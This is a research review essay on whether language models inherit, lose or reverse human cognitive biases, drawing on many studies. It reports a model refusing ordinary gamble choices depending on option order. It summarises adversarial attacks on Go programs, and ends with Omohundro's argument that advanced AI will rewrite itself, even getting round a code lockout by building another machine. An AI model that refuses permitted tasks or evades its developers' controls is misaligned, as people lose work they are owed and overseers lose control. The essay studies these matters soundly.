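Comparing stages shows when a bias appears, but a bias could originate in pretraining and become visible only later. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where biases originate by training two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. These datasets contain example requests with good replies. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2 and T5's had used Flan, so the experiment also trained each model on the dataset used for the other.

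They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, producing twelve models, because chance details such as the order of the examples also affect the result. If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases, and if they come from pretraining, models with the same pretrained starting point should have similar biases.

The researchers then measured 32 biases in each model by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to one containing a trigger for the bias. To test for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgment, they asked the model to choose an allocation. In the version with the trigger, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction expected of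 humans.

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases. On average, the scores of models with different pretraining were 12% farther apart than the scores of models that shared it. The same comparison for instruction data showed a gap of only 4%. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than instruction data, but the grouping is loose. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 on a common measure of how cleanly items fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random groups scored 0.01. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which may explain some of the effect that the study attributes to pretraining. The swap did not include preference training, so it provides little evidence about the effect of human ratings.

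Even a bias that comes from pretraining may not be human-derived. People overvalue outcomes that are certain compared with ones that are nearly certain. After its original fine-tuning, T5 scored +0.17 on this bias, but OLMo scored −0.13, the reverse of the human pattern. Most of the models kept the same direction of bias when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, so OLMo's reversed bias seems to depend on its pretraining.

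Models seem to acquire national leanings after pretraining. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after the training that follows pretraining. They described incidents such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles, so an impartial model would favour neither overall. The odds of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 siding with China rose from roughly even before the later training to about 18 to 1 after it.

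In six of the seven pairs, the leaning moved in the direction one might guess from the developer's home country. With so few pairs, that could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. A pretrained model may also have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Still, Qwen's developer had pretrained it largely on Chinese text. If that text alone had produced the leaning, the same questions should have revealed it before the later training.

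### Open and hidden prejudice

Training can stop a model from stating a prejudice without removing it from the model's decisions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models spoke positively of African Americans when asked about them directly. But when dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, several models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English low-status jobs, convict them of crimes, and sentence them to death.

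*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that nine of ten models still associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits when judging them as neighbours, and all ten did when judging them as roommates. The models came from several parts of the world, which suggests that the prejudice comes from web text they were all trained on. But developers also borrow one another's training methods and data, so it could instead have entered later in training.

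A weakness in preference training could explain the gap between what models state and what they decide. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so they can easily mark down one that insults a group, but they can't see when a message in African American English gets a less kind reply than the same message in Standard English would have. Each reply may look fine on its own, so the ratings never penalise the difference. They may even increase it, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that scoring networks often give lower scores to text in African American English.

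Refusals can also make a model look less prejudiced than it is. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, tested seven recent models with about 45,000 prompts. In its opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (members of a high and a low Indian caste) should lead a temple committee, but it picks "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about a person who "was considered pure and sacred". Across the seven models, refusals were more common for negative descriptions than for positive ones (8.7% versus 1.0% for caste).

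But their figures also show that the models still often express open prejudice. When the prompts asked directly who should get authority or resources, the models refused only 16% of the time, and their answers matched the stereotype in 98% of the remaining scored cases. When they completed sentences, they refused 10% of the time and matched the stereotype in 82%. The direct questions forced a choice between groups, which probably raised the match rate, but safety training had not removed the association.

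When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, it chose the stereotypical one only 16% of the time, well below the 50% that would show no preference. Human ratings may well have caused this overcorrection, but it is the opposite of the human bias, so it doesn't count as human-derived here. The test will miss some effects of human raters, but it avoids blaming people for every error a model makes.

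Some of a model's biases probably don't come from people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that models prefer text written by other models, a preference they could hardly have learned from human writing. Models can also develop biases about groups that researchers have just invented, even when the groups are equally good.

Training that targets hidden prejudice can reduce it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) used tweets that expressed the same intent in two dialects. Fine-tuning models to treat the dialects equally reduced the hidden prejudice for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement was unreliable when it saw both versions together. Naming the dialects made the prejudice worse, and it remained pronounced even after safety training.

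## Do biases shrink as models become more capable?

Some biases shrink as models improve, others persist, and a few reverse direction. Suppose people are 50 percentage points more likely to gamble when a choice mentions losses instead of gains, and an early model shows the same effect. In a better model, the effect might shrink to 5 points or stay at 50, as in humans. It might also reverse, so that the model is 30 points less likely to gamble when the choice mentions losses. That would still be a bias, because the wording should make no difference, but it would be a non-human one, and a test that looks only for human errors would miss it.

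"More capable" can mean several things. Researchers have compared newer models with older ones, large models with small ones, and models trained to reason with models trained mainly for conversation. They have also let the same model reason for longer. These changes may not all have the same effect on bias.

### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues found that progress had opposite effects on models' beliefs and preferences. They put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. From each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, they chose a large recent model, a smaller one of the same generation, and an older one. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a model neglects base rates, and six tested preferences, including Kahneman and Tversky's paired gambles. Each model answered each question 100 times.

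The four large recent models were mostly rational about beliefs and often human-like in their preferences. The table counts the questions on which a model gave that kind of answer more than half the time:

| Model | Rational on beliefs (of 10) | Human-like on preferences (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Better models made fewer human-like errors on belief questions but more on preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, got five belief questions right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

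Two longer tasks showed the same split, although only six of the twelve models could read the charts. In the first, the models saw at least 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The smaller models, like people, expected unusually high or low values to last longer than they did, while the larger models were more accurate. In the second, the models saw a chart of a share price and decided how much to invest. Eye-catching features of the chart, which also influence human investors, influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones.

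Bini and colleagues suggest that more data and computing power help a model find the right statistical answer, while preference training makes its choices more like those of human raters. They did not test either explanation. When they told the models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility, the answers became only slightly more rational.

A model can also become more human in some ways and less human in others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, gave four successive OpenAI models a gambling task that 747 people had already completed. In each of 90 rounds, the player chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Each model completed the task 30 times. The researchers estimated how heavily each player weighed losses against gains.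 At a weight of 1, losing ten points matters as much as gaining ten, and at higher weights the loss matters more.

GPT-3.5 weighed losses more heavily than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the human level, and GPT-4.1 weighed losses less heavily than gains. The models therefore became more like people between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but less like them between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so comparing only two models could mislead someone about the overall trend.

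GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did but treated losses differently. Measuring only how often it gambled would have made it look human-like. Its choices were also more predictable than people's.

### Larger models with old errors

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey, covering 45 models and eight biases. The team wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, used software to vary the details and amount of context, and collected nearly 2.9 million answers. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

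Larger models tended to show less bias, but how much less is unclear because the paper gives 39.5% both as the share of cases in which model size reduces bias and as the largest reduction. The improvement also varied by bias. Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided the framing error in 82% of its answers, compared with 26% for the older and smaller Phi-3.5-mini, but it was slightly less likely to avoid reading a good or bad meaning into ambiguous events (62% against 67%).

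Some of the bias that Knipper and colleagues measured is not an error by the usual standards of belief and choice. In one scenario, a model has to guess which of two people is a therapist and which is an electrician. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. They count a model as biased if it picks the well-dressed person as the therapist, but clothes are evidence about someone's job. They also count it as biased if it takes a guaranteed 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, which a cautious but consistent person might do.

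A task with a known best answer avoids this problem. In the newsvendor problem, a shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave it to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Each item sold for 12 francs, and unsold items were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. The order with the highest average profit is the number *q* for which

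P(demand ≤ *q*) = (price − cost) / price

If an item costs 3 francs, the right side is 0.75, so the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, the right side is 0.25, and the best order is 75. People order too little in the first case and too much in the second. The models made 15 decisions in a row and learned the actual demand and profit after each. Their average orders, without any hint of the formula, were:

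| | Cost 3 (best order 225) | Cost 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 148 | 158 |

All three models erred in the same direction as people. At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered about 100 items too many, an error 70% larger than people made. Liu and colleagues call this a "paradox of intelligence" because they regard GPT-4 as the most sophisticated of the three. But at the lower cost, GPT-4 came closest to the best order and the small Llama model did worst. Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-4o as nearly optimal. That fits its results when demand followed a skewed distribution, where it missed the best order by less than four items, but not the results in the table.

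The models' errors at the higher cost also differ somewhat from people's. The usual explanation for the human error is that people start from average demand, about 150, and adjust too little. Their average order of 134 fits this explanation because it lies between 150 and the best order, 75. All three models ordered more than 150, moving away from the best order. GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount whether an item cost 3 francs or 9.

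Chen, one of the researchers, said in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that GPT-4 would calculate the best order correctly and then depart from it by adjusting for risk. He added that newer models still show biases, though not always for the same reasons, and that some make new kinds of error.

### Training models to reason

Reasoning models behave very differently from conversational ones when they choose between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States, and compared both groups with a hypothetical agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. They used only three basic pairs of gambles, but varied the order of the options, the wording in terms of gains or losses, the kind of explanation they asked for, and how they presented the odds.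 They measured whether a model's choices changed across these versions in the same way as the hypothetical agent's.

Among the leading models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the payoff maximiser, while the conversational models were all below 0.5. People had a correlation of 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the highest payoff.

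The conversational models were less rational, but they did not closely resemble people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most similar to people, with a correlation of only 0.42. Switching between gain and loss wording and changing the order of the options both affected the conversational models more than they affected people. Much of the irrationality that reasoning training removed was therefore inconsistency that people do not share.

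To find out what made the difference, Ge and colleagues compared mathematical and conversational versions of the same open models. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B was far closer to the payoff maximiser than the conversational version, and they found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. Training in mathematical reasoning appears to be responsible, though it is less clear which part of it matters. They tested copies of the open models saved after each training stage and found that neither preference training nor training on checkable answers had a systematic effect. They suspect the earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

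The advantage of reasoning training shrank when the models had to work out the odds for themselves. Instead of being told that there was a 70% chance of $100, a model might see a list of 20 past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of nothing. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, but most of the open reasoning models moved far from the payoff maximiser. Part of this shift may be a sensible response to the sample, since 15 wins out of 20 suggest a 75% chance when the true chance is 70%. Many models did better with 100 past results than with 20, which fits this explanation.

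Reasoning also makes models less generous in economic games, as Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. In their first game, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. With four players, everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. But each player gets 50 points more by keeping their points, whatever the others do, so a player who keeps them while the other three contribute gets 250.

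*Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time. Adding five or six reasoning steps cut this rate nearly in half, and asking the model to reflect on its first answer cut it by 58%. Li and Shirado then tested ten models in six games. Reasoning models gave less than conversational models from the same company, but they were not consistently more or less willing to punish selfish players. In mixed groups, the conversational models also became less cooperative, and Petrova quotes Li as saying that their collective performance fell by 81%.

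The human habit of cooperating weakened with reasoning, which may or may not be desirable. This change does not count as more or less bias, because both the generous and the selfish choice can be consistent.

### More time to think

If models become less biased by working through a problem, more thinking should reduce their biases further. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this prediction with 12,350 calls to seven models from four families. The test had 30 scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a trigger, such as an irrelevant number. The model answered each version ten times, on a scale of seven or eleven options.

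The bias score is the average shift between the two versions, divided by the largest shift the scale allows. A positive score means a shift in the same direction as humans, as in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment. On an eleven-option scale, the largest possible shift is 10, so a move in the average from 5 to 7 gives a score of 0.2.

The reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their bias scores were on average 0.031 larger in absolute value, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model.

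The directions were more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | Human direction in all seven models |
| Framing | −0.336 | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven models, but uneven across scenarios |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
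| Availability | −0.035 | No clear effect |

Anchoring, a human bias, persisted despite both reasoning training and longer thinking. An irrelevant number moved answers by about 1.6 steps on the eleven-option scale. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth.

Kraishan points out that an agent that maximises its average payoff would also get a strongly negative score on the loss-aversion scenarios. If the models were doing that, the loss-aversion result, the largest reversal in the table, would not be a bias. The framing result is harder to dismiss this way, because both versions of each framing scenario give the same relevant information.

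### What the newest models do

The latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic bias tests, according to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026). Studies that use less familiar material have more mixed results.

The most detailed evidence on risk comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and measured the guaranteed amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. A model that maximises its average payoff should switch at around 10, which this test records as about 9.5 because the offers rise in whole tokens. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for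 GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The models also became less sensitive to changes in how the researchers put the question.

Being neutral about risk isn't more rational than being cautious. The stronger evidence of less bias is that the newer models gave the same answer when only irrelevant details changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of the changes in order, layout or answer format moved the switching point by more than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Showing it the offers together instead of separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the reverse.)

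Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model in each of seven families, using gambles set in realistic stories. In six families, the newer model more often chose the option with the highest average payoff. The researchers then had two other models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of a different option. The older models had usually calculated the average payoff correctly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 followed the story over the calculation more often than their successors did.

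Greater consistency may not always be an improvement. A story can contain a good reason to avoid a gamble, such as a legal limit or an irreversible loss. Such details barely affected the choices of some of the newest models. These models became more consistent partly because they didn't use information that a careful person would.

The newest models are cautious about some gambles. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from roughly zero to 8%. People also become more cautious as the stakes rise, so the models may have learned this from human text, but training them to be careful could have the same effect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose among investments with stated average returns and levels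 of risk. Every model was cautious, but irrelevant features of the menu of options did not affect their choices.

Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose between a gamble and a certain option. In a scenario about an AI's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. This order effect is large and has no obvious human equivalent. It may come from a safety filter and have little to do with how the model weighs risks.

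Order also matters when models have to search for evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds so that models could not rely on remembered facts. In one experiment, the first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral document. The researchers changed only whether the correct or the misleading document came first. Putting the misleading document first increased wrong answers by 45.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 for Opus 5, 16.5 for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 15 for Sonnet 5, so newer models were not clearly better.

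When the researchers instead put all the evidence in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The search task allowed only three actions, including searches and opening documents, so a model might not read everything. This limit explains Opus 5's errors fairly well. Opus 5 never chose the misleading answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document after seeing the misleading one listed first, but it chose that answer in 43% of the other 142 trials. The limit does not explain the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model opened the correct document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

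Other triggers affected the same models differently. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but did not reduce Opus 5's. After ten steps of fruitless work, Opus 5 was 15 points less likely to change its approach than after a neutral history of the same length. GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 points less likely. This resembles people's reluctance to abandon a failing project, which psychologists link partly to feeling responsible for the earlier decision. But telling the models that someone else had done the work made no detectable difference.

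Xiao and Yu did not test people, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less biased than a human researcher limited to three clicks. Outside the experiment, search engines tend to put better sources first, so some trust in the first result is reasonable.

### Why the results disagree

Sorted by outcome, the clearest results look like this:

| Outcome | Examples |
|---|---|
| Less bias | Belief questions in newer and larger models, and gambles with stated odds in reasoning models |
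| Human direction | Preference questions in the large models of 2023–24, and anchoring in Kraishan's scenarios |
| Non-human direction | Framing in Kraishan's scenarios |
| Hard to classify | Cooperation, caution at high stakes, and the order of search results |

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and later results from Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the drift towards human preferences has since reversed in several model families, at least for gambles with stated odds. But age can't explain why Ge and colleagues found a large benefit from reasoning and Kraishan found none, because both tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

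The difference between the tasks, which was large, seems a better explanation. Ge and colleagues gave the models gambles with known payoffs and probabilities, so a short calculation shows which option has the higher average payoff. Kraishan asked for judgements about management decisions, where the model has to decide what matters before it can calculate anything. Reasoning training is largely practice at problems with definite answers, so it should help more with the gambles.

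A model can still show a bias on a problem it can calculate, however. GPT-4 worked out the best newsvendor order and then changed it, and the older models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study also had the right number available. Newer models mainly became more likely to act on the calculation. This also helps explain the split between beliefs and preferences. A question about probability usually has one right answer, but a model choosing between gambles can calculate correctly and then choose as a person would.

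Memorization could also explain this split. Textbooks give the correct answers to famous probability puzzles, but for famous gambles they mostly report what people chose. A larger model that remembered more of this literature would look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences, even if it made decisions the same way as a smaller model. Nobody has shown that this happened in Bini and colleagues' experiment, but models can do well on a familiar question without having learned the principle behind it.

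The best demonstration comes from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which tested Jev, a model designed to make quick decisions and return probabilities instead of text. One task asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely, because everyone who fits it also fits the first. Jev answered the classic version of this question correctly all 500 times, but answered wrongly all 500 times when the researchers changed the details. Across 30 such tasks, it broke the rule in 54% of its answers.

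Jev is a specialised model, so the 54% is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 or Opus 5. But the result is a good reason to discount success on classic tests, including that of the latest commercial models. The experiments with new gambles and fictional worlds deserve more weight.

Whether a study detects a bias also depends on how it scores answers. Knipper and colleagues counted only answers in the human direction, so a model whose framing effect had reversed would have looked resistant to framing. Imperatrice and colleagues would have found almost no framing effect in Jev if they had recorded only its choices. In the classic framing problem, changing the wording from gains to losses reduced its choices of the certain option only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by about 34 percentage points. In an altered version of the problem, its choices did not change,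 but the probability moved about 11 points in the opposite direction.

Several of these studies also use very few questions. Kraishan's 12,350 calls cover only five scenarios for each bias, and repeating those five doesn't show what would happen with a sixth. If a bias had no real direction, all five would still point the same way by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625). Kraishan therefore treats only the framing reversal as reliable, even though three other biases leaned the same way in every model. Ge and colleagues used three basic pairs of gambles, and Bini and colleagues used six preference questions, so a single unusual question could noticeably change either result.

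Finally, the models in Kraishan's experiment didn't think for long. He allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but at that limit Claude Haiku 4.5 used only about 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and used between 1,000 and 1,700 on average. His results are therefore little evidence about a model that works on a decision for an hour. But short thinking alone can't explain why his results differ from those of Ge and colleagues, who capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and still found reasoning models close to the payoff maximiser. A few hundred tokens are enough to compare two gambles, but nobody knows how many it would take to stop an irrelevant number from influencing a judgement, or whether more thinking would ever be enough.

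## Would a more capable system shed its human biases?

Training could remove a more capable system's human bias if the bias lowers the system's score, or the system could find and remove the bias itself. Developers already train AI systems, so there is evidence about the effects of training. No system can yet freely redesign its own mind, so the case for self-correction is almost entirely theoretical.

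### What training pressure removes

Training on a score removes a bias only if the bias lowers the score. Let *p* be the chance that a model gives the biased answer, and *d* the number of points it loses on average by doing so. In the simplest form of this training, each round pushes the model away from the bias with a strength proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. If the bias doesn't affect the average score, *d* is zero and there is no push. If the scoring favours the bias, *d* is negative and the bias grows. The push is also weak when the model rarely gives any other answer, because it is then rarely rewarded for a better one. At *p* = 99%, the push is about 25 times weaker than at 50%.

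The board game Go is a good place to look for this effect because the rules alone decide who wins. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. One version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. It started with random moves. In each position, a search looked ahead through possible moves and usually found better ones than the neural network picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that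 had defeated Lee.

The 100–0 score is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different neural networks. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that the newer network design added about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A lead of that size predicts about 999 wins in 1,000 games, so the design alone could have produced a score close to 100–0.

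AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it had the same algorithm and design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-made descriptions of the board. Master had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so learning from people had not limited it to a human level. Yet a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. One would expect a result like this if Master had kept some human habits that made it lose games, though the hand-made descriptions may explain part of the gap.

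AlphaGo Zero's moves also suggest that it departed from some human habits. It rediscovered several of the corner sequences that professionals play, but later came to prefer variations that were new to them. It learned "ladders", long chasing captures that human beginners study early, only late in its training. It found some human moves without human data, so a system can resemble people without having copied them.

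DeepMind said the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", Scientific American reported. But programs of this kind turned out to have limits of their own.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by playing itself. They used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did so by luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones.

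Human experts learned the trick and used it by hand to beat several superhuman programs. Searching more positions helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of its games when it examined ten million per move. An earlier attack had tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. The researchers blocked that attack with a fixed rule, then trained the attacker further, which produced the ring trick. The weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against it.

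Wang and colleagues describe these blunders as quite different from human mistakes. Self-play had presumably removed the errors that made KataGo lose to copies of itself. But a copy with the same blind spot would seldom attack a ring properly, so misjudging one had almost no effect on KataGo's results in training. In the formula above, *d* was close to zero until KataGo faced a new opponent.

### Mathematics that experts did not expect

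Language models start from human text, so mathematics is a more relevant test for them than Go. In 2026 AI systems disproved two expectations that mathematicians had held for decades and that would have appeared in the models' training data.

One concerned how fast matrices, which are grids of numbers, can be multiplied. The textbook method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought it down to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many experts thought it would eventually reach 2, and *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave 2 as the conjectured exponent in August 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions on the matter came down to a sense of how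 the world should be.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof, written by an internal model, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Its October paper had given methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as one likes, and in the November paper it argues that no method can go below 9/4 (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). For matrices with a million rows, *n*^(9/4) is about 32 times *n*². The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number than by the prospect of proving that the exponent is above 2 at all.

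The proof of the limit works by contradiction. It starts with networks that check whether a list contains a repeated item. A faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress many of these networks into one that is smaller than a known minimum size.

The other expectation concerned how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He found grids with *n*^(1 + ε) such pairs, where ε shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. According to OpenAI, mathematicians widely believed this rate was about the best possible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

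The model's instructions were neutral, requiring a complete proof or disproof of the conjecture, and the model tried to disprove it, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how another AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and cut off from the internet, later reached the central idea of the disproof after 15 rounds of exploration. This second result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke of one model.

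The two cases show that a model can learn from text written by people who expected one answer and still find the other. But neither expectation was a bias in the sense used here. A mathematician who gave the unit distance conjecture an 80% chance of being true had not broken any rule of probability, because the less likely answer is sometimes correct.

These examples do not show how often this happens. A result that overturns an expectation attracts more attention than one that confirms it, and nobody has published a count of the attempts in which a model followed expert opinion and failed. The neutral instructions may also have helped. In the experiments on hints, models sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because the user suggested it, so a model told to prove a false conjecture might have wasted its effort on the proof.

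### Where nobody can check the answer

In Go and mathematics, unlike in most areas of human judgement, the score doesn't depend on what people think of the answer. A Go program that drops a respected opening and wins more games scores higher, whatever professionals think of its style. A proof can be correct even if its conclusion disappoints every expert who reads it.

Even in mathematics, people still do some of the checking. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version of the unit distance disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The 14,831-line proof assumes two results from earlier work, so the researchers compared those two statements with the original sources by hand. Someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения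 матриц* (2026), Lean verified the matrix result only for methods that never divide, while the written proof also allows division. A specialist can find and examine these small gaps.

Many judgements have no such check, so human raters have to supply the score. If the raters share a bias, training will reward it. For example, if raters pick the biased answer in 60% of comparisons, then under the standard formula for preference training, the scoring network learns to score it about 0.4 points higher than the unbiased one. A more capable model may then become better at finding the biased answer, because that answer scores higher.

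Some questions fall in between. A forecast can be scored once its date has passed, so training on enough forecasts would gradually remove a system's base-rate neglect. But a forecast about the next fifty years can't be scored in time to help, and we often can't learn what would have happened under a different decision. For example, an employer who rejects a good applicant out of prejudice seldom finds out that the applicant was good.

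Practice at problems with checkable answers might also improve judgement on problems without them. Tests of language models give only mixed support for this. Reasoning models did better on gambles with stated odds, but irrelevant numbers still swayed their management decisions. Successes in Go and mathematics can't settle the question, because they all involved results that could be checked.

### A system that corrects itself

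Training pressure needs somebody to supply a score. A system that could inspect and alter itself might also remove biases that its developers had never noticed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to make their own behaviour more rational unless something counteracts the tendency. Applied to a human bias, his argument has five premises and a conclusion:

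1. The system has goals.
2. The bias costs it something by the standard of those goals.
3. It can detect the bias.
4. It can change itself.
5. The change is worth its cost.
6. So the system will remove the bias.

Omohundro illustrated the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it finds a more efficient algorithm today, it will play better for the rest of its existence, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot of effort. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, he added that locking the robot out of its own code might not stop it from improving on its program, because it could, for example, build another machine to run the improved version.

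He also thought self-correction would go further than outside pressure. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting, whereas a system that studies its own design could look for every weakness that a rival might exploit later.

Premises 3 and 4 are mostly false for today's models. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change because AIs will either learn to edit their own weights or design successors that are easier to understand.

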